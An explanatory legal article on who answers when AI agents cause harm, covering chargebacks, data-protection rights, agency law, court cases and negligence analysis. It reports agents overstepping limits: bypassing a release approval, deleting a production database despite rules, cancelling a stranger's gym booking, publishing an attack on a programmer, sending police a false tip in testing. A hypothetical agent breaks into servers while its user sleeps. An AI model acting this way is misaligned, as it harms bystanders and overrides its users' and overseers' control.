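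Her remaining option is the company that supplied the agent. Her loss is arguably the $700 above the limit, or all $900 if she would never have travelled at that price. Goodwin thinks the law is least settled between the user and the supplier, and that the result will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Her explicit $200 limit makes this case easier than Goodwin's own example, in which the agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned the connection time because a human travel agent would not have needed to be told.

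Visa now requires companies that offer agentic payments to verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and keep records. A company that ignored a $200 limit would have trouble showing that it had complied. Following Visa's rules protects a company from network penalties, but, as Goodwin points out, customers can still bring claims against it.

Sellers have a fair objection to making reversals easier. An airline that honestly sells a ticket to someone's agent bears the loss if the card company reverses the charge. Goodwin warns that customers who simply regret a purchase may claim a failure of delivery, and that payment processors may penalise or drop sellers with too many chargebacks. Small sellers can't easily pass the cost to the agent's supplier by contract. If refunds became automatic, some would probably stop selling to agents.

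### Cancelling the purchase itself

Payment systems mostly check who is paying and with what permission. *RAILS* points out that a user can be worse off even when an honest merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, because the agent may have ordered the wrong thing. The user then needs a way to reverse the purchase.

In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sometimes provides one. This is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It helps an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system, which the Act calls an "electronic agent". Imagine someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. They can escape the purchase if:

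1. the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake;
2. they promptly tell the seller about it and say that they did not mean to be bound;
3. they take reasonable steps to return what they received, or follow the seller's reasonable instructions about it;
4. they have not used it or benefited from it.

The seller's terms cannot take this right away. It suits customers of a company that sells *through* an agent quite well, for example when a sales agent treats a casual remark as an order and ships the goods at once. It suits the user of a buying agent much less well, because the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and in the ticket case the individual said $200 and meant it. Her lawyer could reply that the agent was her tool, so its error was hers. Even then, the airline's website almost certainly showed the price and a button to go back, which gave the agent a chance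 to correct the mistake before it clicked "confirm". She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake or argue that an agent's contract does not bind its user.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they usually don't need to show a mistake. The period runs from delivery for goods and generally from the date of the contract for services. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a simple cancellation function on their websites. If an agent has ordered the wrong item, cancelling this way is better than arguing about whether the agent had authority to buy it. But the right does not cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order, and the consumer may have to pay for the return. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, so buyers there depend on the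 shop's returns policy.

A user can complain to the agent's supplier as well as the shop. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper by the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a hypothetical service that watches a customer's spending, switches suppliers and buys things within limits the customer has set. It recommends safeguards including confirmation before high-risk actions, good logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside its instructions. The paper creates no new right to a refund. Like IMDA's group, the CMA holds that existing consumer law covers what businesses do through agents.

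Coyle expects many errors by agents to count as a badly performed service under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015. The customer can then ask the supplier to redo the job or reduce the price. But a new search would do little for a customer left with a non-refundable ticket, and even a full refund of a £5 monthly subscription would cover little of the ticket's price. A supplier that secretly designed its agent to favour expensive options could face a more serious claim for misrepresentation, but the customer would need evidence of that design.

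Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can look at complaints against banks for free. Customers normally have six months after the bank's final answer to bring a complaint. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, the bank must obey it. A company that supplies only the agent may fall outside the scheme. IMDA's group listed simplified dispute resolution among the ideas worth studying for people with little bargaining power. For losses of a few hundred dollars, a simpler process might help more than a change in liability law.

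### Challenging a decision or a false statement

A rejected job applicant has no payment to dispute, but in the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help. It restricts *solely* automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This is one of the few routes open to people who are not the organisation's customers.

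For example, an applicant whom a CV-screening agent rejects could write to the employer and ask for a person to reconsider the application. The employer would normally have a month to reply. The reviewer needs real authority to change the result, because a person who approves whatever the software suggests doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. But the applicant only has a right to a review, so the reviewer can reach the same decision, and the employer may have filled the job by then.

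The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* makes it harder for employers to argue that a decision wasn't automated because a human made the final choice. The court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks applicants for a recruiter who looks only at the top ten. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make more decisions automatically but keeps the right to ask for human intervention.

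Article 86 of the AI Act would add a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions made using AI for most of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply where a human took the final decision. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act but relies on the same high-risk category, so until that date a deployer can argue that the right has no practical effect. The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful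 information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so an applicant should cite that as well.

In the United States, a person's rights after an automated decision depend on the type of decision. Federal law generally requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. This applies even if the lender uses an AI agent. No general federal law gives a rejected job applicant the right to have a person review the decision.

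A person harmed by a false statement can sometimes have it corrected or removed. If a company's agent falsely writes in a customer's file that he threatened staff, the GDPR lets him demand a correction, normally within a month. For public posts, the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report content they consider illegal and to decide on the report in a timely way. On larger platforms, a person can appeal within the platform and then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In the United States, platforms usually have no legal duty to remove a false post about someone. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is a narrow exception that gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. It would not have covered the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh.

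### Complaining to a regulator

Anyone can complain to a regulator, even about an agent they never used, and regulators can demand records that a private person can't get. American officials began to speak much more firmly about agents in late 2026. On 25 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told a Reuters event that he rejects the idea of agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" Ferguson wanted to use existing consumer protection and product liability law before asking for new powers.

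This would prevent a company from using its agent's autonomy as an excuse, but Ferguson's argument is weaker when an agent breaks its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson's claim that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems following their developers' instructions. Brinsa's counterexample is a coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, despite explicit safety rules. A person had still given the agent access to a token that could delete the data. Ferguson's remarks also stated enforcement policy, and no court has endorsed them. As a commissioner in 2024, he had objected to holding an AI writing service responsible merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews.

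On 30 September, an official said the FTC would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI evaluation group METR. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October with a warning to the whole industry. The statement demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). It did not specify consequences for companies that refuse, or set up a way for a harmed person to make a claim. If a false tip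 named a real person, that person would have to ask the police directly to correct their records.

Regulators sometimes get money for individuals. The FTC obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay over claims about what its AI "robot lawyer" could do. In the UK, businesses whose AI agents break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of turnover and may have to compensate consumers, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator can investigate a complaint but cannot award compensation.

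No regulator appears to publish figures on how often complaints about agents lead to payment. The FTC's general record suggests that it is rare. In 2024 its actions led to about $340 million in refunds, less than 3% of the more than $12 billion that people reported losing to fraud that year. The comparison is rough, since refunds often concern older cases. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made refunds harder to obtain, because in many cases the FTC must now finish a proceeding inside the agency before it can ask a court for the money. A customer who waits for an FTC refund will have missed the deadline for a chargeback.

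## When must a person or company answer for what its agent did?

If nobody will voluntarily reverse an agent's act, the harmed person may have to sue, and then needs a legal reason to treat the act as that of a person or company. Lawyers call this attribution. The obvious starting point is agency law, which covers when one person must answer for another who acts on their behalf. Courts developed it for people and companies, and it only partly fits software. In the few cases so far, courts have often taken the simpler approach of treating the software's output as the company's own.

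### Agency law between people

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) breaks its definition into four elements:

1. the principal shows that they want the agent to act for them;
2. the agent acts on the principal's behalf;
3. the principal has the right to control the agent;
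4. the agent agrees, or simply does the work.

The agent must also be loyal, which means putting the principal's interests first.

Whether a principal must honour a deal the agent made depends on the agent's authority. *Actual authority* covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable, has probably stayed within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

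*Apparent authority* can bind companies as well as cardholders. If a company makes someone its vice-president of operations and gives them business cards, a seller who reasonably believes this person is allowed to sign a large order can usually hold the company to it, even if the company had privately forbidden it. Under *ratification*, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and accepts it, for instance by keeping the goods, must honour it.

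Different rules apply when an agent injures someone or commits another tort. An employer is vicariously liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of their work, such as careless driving on a delivery round. The victim doesn't have to show that the employer did anything wrong. Employers are usually not vicariously liable for the torts of independent contractors, who decide how to do the job. But an employer can be liable for its own negligence if it carelessly chose or supervised the employee or contractor.

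### What changes when the agent is software

According to the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that several scholars disagree and that the Restatement qualifies its statement with "at present" and cites only one article to support it.

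A program cannot legally consent to act for someone, owe them loyalty or be a defendant. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user of the software needs a claim against the company instead, and might never learn about the cheaper offer.

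People on the other side of an AI agent's deal also lose claims they would have against a human agent. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal doesn't have to honour the deal, the other side can sue the agent, because anyone who acts for another implicitly promises that they have permission. If the agent never mentioned a principal, the other side can hold the agent personally to the contract. Both claims are worthless against software. So if a court applied the limits on authority to AI agents without replacing the human agent's own liability, the other side would have less protection than it has now.

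Courts can avoid asking whether an AI agent agreed to act for someone by treating it as a tool, because a person who acts through a tool has acted themselves. They can also hold a company responsible for software wherever it would have been responsible for a human doing the same job. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) supports this second approach, arguing that companies would otherwise have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI that is cheaper and also frees them from liability for mistakes.

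Legislation settles part of the question for contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it without human review. But the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act leaves courts to decide when it is.

### Treating the output as the company's own

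The best-known case concerns Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare for flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within the week. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

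Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, without a lawyer. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, though people often quote it as the airline's own words. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

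Rivers reached this result without agency law, by finding negligent misrepresentation, a tort in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without such evidence. That is encouraging for customers, though other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The ruling is less useful to third parties, because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and the loss came from relying on what the chatbot said.

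In June 2026 a German court took a similar view of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It held Google liable because the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Unlike a list of search results, they are new text that Google's software writes from other people's pages. The ruling may not stand, since Schneier discusses what would follow "if" it holds.

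This reasoning could help someone who has never dealt with the company. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender. The harm in such a case comes from other people reading the summary, so it doesn't matter whether he relied on it himself.

Both decisions concerned words that a company's software produced on the company's own service. But an agent often acts on someone else's system, as Andrew Bird's did when it cancelled a stranger's place in the gym's booking software. The agent may also not be run by a business. The anonymous operator whose agent wrote a blog post attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh was running an experiment, so a court could not call the post an expression of business activities. It would need another reason to hold the operator responsible, such as the fact that the operator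 set up the agent and the blog.

### A software supplier as the employers' legal agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He was turned down every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. The laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording.

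Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin threw out the claims of intentional discrimination and, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. As Chang recounts, she reasoned that the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria, because it was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished between giving this work to a person and giving it to software.

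Since Workday can consent and can be sued, the main difficulty is control. Employers cannot see how the software ranks people, so Workday can argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that a principal needs only the *right* to control an agent, even if it never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. That seems right, but customers have some of these powers over almost any online service. Chang therefore relies on a second limit, that the supplier must take a real part in the decision, so a company that only stores applications in a database would not be a legal agent.

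The case had grown a great deal by late 2026, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone:

- In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a nationwide age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.
- On 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she rejected Workday's argument that the age law does not let job applicants challenge practices that disproportionately exclude older people. She dismissed some California claims and one disability claim but let the plaintiffs amend them.
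- On 22 June she allowed the amended claims to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one of them concerns "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. She also held that California law can cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters.
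- On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to let the other claims go ahead as class actions. It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people in the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes its description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

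If courts uphold the agent theory, a rejected applicant could sue one supplier instead of a hundred employers, and the employers would remain liable. People harmed in other ways can't automatically rely on the theory, because it depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination laws. It also doesn't settle who answers for an AI agent that someone runs at home.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

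Some legal claims depend on what a person knew, which is awkward when no person was involved at the time. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. IMDA explains that Quoine failed to update some security credentials, which cut the exchange off from outside price data. As a result, B2C2's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

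Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a person can escape a contract if they made a serious mistake and the other side knew about it. Since both sides had traded through programs, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake by the other side, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

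The majority's approach is much harder to apply to an AI agent than to B2C2's program, which followed fixed rules. Suppose an airline's sales agent offers a $900 ticket for $9 and a customer's agent buys it overnight. The engineers who built the customer's agent knew nothing about this sale, and the customer was asleep. If only their knowledge counts, the customer keeps the ticket, even if the agent recorded that the price was an obvious error. IMDA's group worried that people who control agents could escape responsibility this way, by saying they never contemplated the agent's choice. Mance's approach avoids that problem, because nobody could reasonably think $9 was the intended price. But it creates uncertainty, because a seller who regrets selling the same ticket for $600 could also argue that any reasonable buyer would have noticed the mistake.

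### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, whether a hobbyist or a large company. Baker McKenzie explains that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

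Suppose someone's AI agent is accused of deleting a neighbour's business records. The owner can no longer avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The owner can still argue that a failed disk destroyed the records, that no reasonable person could have foreseen the deletion, or that the neighbour was partly to blame for keeping no backup.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not reduce what the claimant must prove, so it does not create strict liability. The neighbour would still have to prove negligence, so an owner who took sensible precautions can win.

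The ban may also be easier to get around than it looks. A defendant who can't argue that the agent acted autonomously can still use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Judges will have to tell this permitted argument apart from the forbidden one. The law should still stop defendants in California from making anything like Air Canada's argument.

### When the agent disobeys

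Attribution is hardest when an agent does something its user or deployer had forbidden. IMDA's group discussed a real case in which an agent fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve any release, but was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

Suppose the fix had damaged a customer's data. If a human engineer had released it, the company would probably be liable despite its rule, because employees who do their job in a forbidden way usually remain within the scope of their work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had expressly told drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing its business, even though he did it badly.

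Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. If courts applied this by analogy, they could ask whether the agent's act was a step towards its task. Both releasing the fix and cancelling another member's place to move Bird up the list were steps towards the agent's task. IMDA also mentions an agent that began using computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which would be a harder case if the mining had nothing to do with its task.

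This is still only an analogy. Vicarious liability normally requires a tort by the person who acted, and a program cannot commit one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, also takes the view that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI itself. An employer can be vicariously liable in the ordinary way for an employee who carelessly deploys an agent at work, but that wouldn't help against Bird, who was using the agent for himself.

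Apparent authority solves part of the problem for customers. If a shop puts an agent on its website to handle refunds, a customer can reasonably believe the agent is allowed to promise one. The shop may then have to pay, even if it had secretly told the agent to refuse every request. The shop could weaken the customer's claim by clearly warning that staff must approve all refunds. Many companies also use their terms to shift risk to users.

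Third parties can seldom use this argument, because it depends on what the principal led them to believe. The displaced gym member had never heard of Bird or his agent, so the member could not have relied on any authority Bird appeared to give it. Defamation is a partial exception in American law. If an agent with apparent authority makes a false statement about someone on a company's behalf, the company can be liable to that person, because the people who heard the statement took it as the company's.

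A user's permission also doesn't entitle an agent to use other people's systems. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that entered password-protected parts of Amazon's site through customers' accounts. Baker McKenzie reports that a district court temporarily barred the agent and was not persuaded that it automatically shared its users' right to access those areas. The order is on hold during an appeal. If the court's reasoning is upheld, a company that builds an agent may have to answer directly for which systems the agent accesses, even when it is doing what the user asked.

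Some scholars think an agent's autonomy could leave nobody responsible for the harm it causes. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction and had no practical way to supervise what followed. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the agent's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it. Their example relies heavily on details of copyright law, but in a negligence case, giving an agent broad powers and no supervision could itself be the careless act.

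A principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt warns that applying this rule too literally to AI could let a company reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

Kolt proposes different remedies from Riedl and Desai, mainly because they have different victims in mind. For Riedl and Desai, the "third party" is the business on the other side of a purchase. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they represent, and they expect payment systems to catch most mistakes. They say a bank can often undo a purchase if the user believes the agent exceeded its authority, which is too optimistic given the limits on chargebacks. Disclosure would help a restaurant decide whether to accept an agent's booking, but it would do little for a diner who can't get a table because agents have taken them all.

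Kolt is also concerned with people outside the transaction, and uses agency law as a source of ideas without arguing that courts must apply it to software. Kolt would consider who has the resources to put the harm right and who could have prevented it, which depends on who knew about the agent's weaknesses and could change its design or operation. Kolt would also borrow the rule that a principal is liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, which could apply even if the agent disobeyed. But Kolt doubts whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Kolt also warns that expecting more care from specialised agents, as the law does from human specialists, might lead rich developers to leave that market to companies with less money and worse safety.

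In the gym case, these criteria apply to several parties. Bird could have required the agent to ask before changing any booking. OpenClaw's creator could have built in that step, and Anthropic could have trained the model to refuse. Anthropic also has by far the most money. Kolt's approach gives reasons to make each of them pay something, but no formula for dividing the payment.

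## Can a victim win in negligence when the agent did something nobody asked for?

A victim can win in negligence even if nobody wanted or expected what the agent did, because negligence depends on how carefully people behaved beforehand. The careless act might be selling an agent without a reliable way to stop it, or leaving one unattended with too much access. For each defendant, the victim still has to prove duty, breach, causation and a loss that was not too remote.

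IMDA's discussion paper illustrates these steps with a hypothetical user, Alice. She uses Company Y's personal assistant, an AI agent that operates a web browser much as a person would. Y's terms forbid illegal uses and warn that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions, for which the user remains responsible. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with cloud provider Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

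Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance then and the agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and accidentally makes other people's documents public. Identity thieves use the leaked data to steal money from some of those people. The agent's recorded reasoning was that breaking in was a high-impact step that would normally need Alice's permission, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

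Z and the strangers both want compensation. The main candidates to pay it are Alice, Y (the system provider) and the developer of the AI model. Another company supplied the tool that let the agent click and type in the browser, but the tool worked properly. IMDA's group thought that company's liability might depend on how the agent got in, for example, on whether it went through a website known to be harmful that the tool could have blocked.

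### Did anyone owe the strangers a duty?

Singapore's courts ask whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether policy reasons count against a duty. IMDA's group generally agreed that harm to Z and the strangers was foreseeable if any of the parties was careless. Proximity was harder to establish because Y had never dealt with the strangers, and a duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. One possible reply in the paper is that companies intend people to use their agents on a large scale, and customers often expect the companies to fix security holes. Some members also argued that whoever has the most control over an agent ought to have its potential victims in mind.

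The strangers' claim is weakest on duty, because they lost only money. If the agent had run them over while driving a car, few judges would hesitate to find a duty of care. For purely financial loss, an English court would normally look for some sign that the defendant had taken on responsibility towards them, but none of Y, the developer or Alice knew they existed. Singapore's single test leaves more room for argument, but the strangers would still have to explain why Y owed a duty to them and not to everyone with documents online.

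They have a much closer relationship with Z, which was storing their documents. Some American case law supports a claim of that kind. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that an employer had a duty to take care of the employee data it collected, and that the employees could sue over its theft even though their losses were purely financial. But in IMDA's example Z had taken industry-standard security measures, so it probably wasn't careless. Z's own claim is stronger than the strangers' because the agent disrupted its servers directly and Alice, as a customer, had presumably agreed to terms that forbid breaking in.

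The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the fullest guidance on how English courts might approach such a case in a Legal Statement on 7 July 2026. The Statement does not bind judges, but the taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the most senior judges in England. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) argued that people will adopt AI with more confidence if they understand who is liable when it causes loss. The Statement covers harm that nobody intended, but it excludes data protection law, which might give the strangers a separate claim against Z.

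In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group the drafters consulted, summarises the Statement's view of liability across the supply chain. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. One reason, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, is that such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable.

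Y is hard to place in these categories because it sells an application that is meant to do almost anything. Its history of software updates might matter, because the taskforce thinks a court is more likely to find that an application developer has taken on a duty if it has sent updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman calls this surprising, since it seems to punish companies for being helpful, but doubts that many would stop sending updates. A company that withheld a safety update would make an injury more likely, and would look careless if a court found a duty anyway.

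The taskforce also considers whether a developer could owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that somebody else misused. This is "not impossible" but likely to be rare. The Statement compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows some customers will stab people but usually isn't liable when they do. A&O Shearman thinks the comparison may be too generous, because someone could do much more damage with an AI model than with a knife. Either way, Alice's case doesn't involve misuse, because she just asked for a place in a class.

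### How much care was enough?

If a court finds a duty, it then has to decide what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. IMDA's group started from what each party controlled:

- The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. It could also have told Y about remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation.
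- Y could have tested whether the finished agent obeyed instructions and stayed within the law, added safeguards if it didn't, and given Alice ways to supervise it.
- Alice could have told the agent to ask first, which she did, and watched what it was doing.

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y marketed the agent to the general public. It doubted that such a user has to constantly watch a general-purpose agent for odd behavior. So a claim against Alice will probably fail at this stage, unless she ignored earlier signs of trouble.

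Members disagreed about how much the developer should have to do. Some would expect it to guard only against general risks, such as false output or vulnerability to malicious instructions, because it can't anticipate every use. Others thought it should do more because it controls the model. Y's warning about "unexpected actions" doesn't settle the matter either, because the strangers never agreed to it and it didn't specify which actions Alice should look out for.

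American lawyers often express the required level of care as a formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Most precautions prevent only some accidents, so B is best compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. English judges weigh the same considerations, usually without the arithmetic.

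Suppose Y's customers give their agents a million tasks. Without further safeguards, one task ends in a break-in that costs other people $200,000. Y could add a check that makes the agent wait for approval before any high-risk step. The numbers are invented, but they show how the test works:

1. The check interrupts one task in a hundred, so users see 10,000 requests.
2. Each takes ten seconds to answer. If a user's time is worth $36 an hour, that is 10 cents a request, or $1,000 altogether.
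3. Some users are asleep. If 5% of the requests go unanswered and each costs the user a missed booking worth $20, that adds $10,000.
4. The total burden is $11,000, ignoring the cost of writing the software.
5. If the check stops 90% of break-ins, it prevents an expected loss of $180,000.

On these figures, Y should have added the check. More intrusive precautions come out differently:

| Precaution, per million tasks | Burden | Expected loss prevented | Due? |
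|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before high-risk steps | $11,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| Approval before every step, at 30 steps a task | More than $3 million | At most $200,000 | No |
| User watches each task for ten minutes | $6 million | At most $200,000 | No |

The last row supports the group's doubts about requiring Alice to watch her agent. In step 3, missed bookings make up most of the burden. Users bear them, while the check mainly benefits strangers. A company that cares only about its customers' convenience might therefore leave out the check even when the formula requires it.

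The answer is sensitive to P. If break-ins happened once in 50 million tasks, the check would prevent only $3,600 of expected loss per million tasks and would not be worth $11,000. The break-even point is about one break-in per 16 million tasks. Y may know from its own tests and incident reports whether the actual rate is higher or lower than that, but the strangers almost certainly don't.

The figure of 90% is also optimistic for some designs. Alice's instruction was a confirmation step that was very easy to add, but it failed because the agent disregarded it. A more reliable check would run in ordinary software outside the model and block the step until Alice tapped "yes". That software would need to detect a break-in made up of individually harmless clicks, which is harder than detecting a payment.

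Some coding agents already have similar checks. Claude Code and Codex can require a user's approval before they run commands or use the network (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). That would help the strangers argue that Y could have done the same at reasonable cost. But Yao adds that these checks are designed around technical risks and may not stop an agent from making a large financial commitment or publishing an accusation.

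Skeptics expect courts to require less. An essay in Noema, written before GPT-5's release, argued that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would provably have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Ryan Calo has also pointed out that the standards of care for AI are unsettled. A claimant may therefore spend years in court arguing about what Y should have done, with few earlier cases to rely on.

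Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge who took that view could find Y careless even if none of its competitors had an approval check.

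The standard is clearer for professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, because courts can ask what competent members of the profession do. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they don't investigate a new AI system properly or don't oversee its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist misses a cancer that an available system would have found. Companies that sell personal assistants have no comparable professional body to define competence.

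### Would more care have prevented the leak?

The claimant must next show that the carelessness caused the loss, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. Even if Alice should have worded her instruction better, the agent seems to have understood it and gone ahead regardless, so better wording would probably not have prevented the loss. This assumes that an agent's stated reasoning reliably shows why it acted, which is often uncertain.

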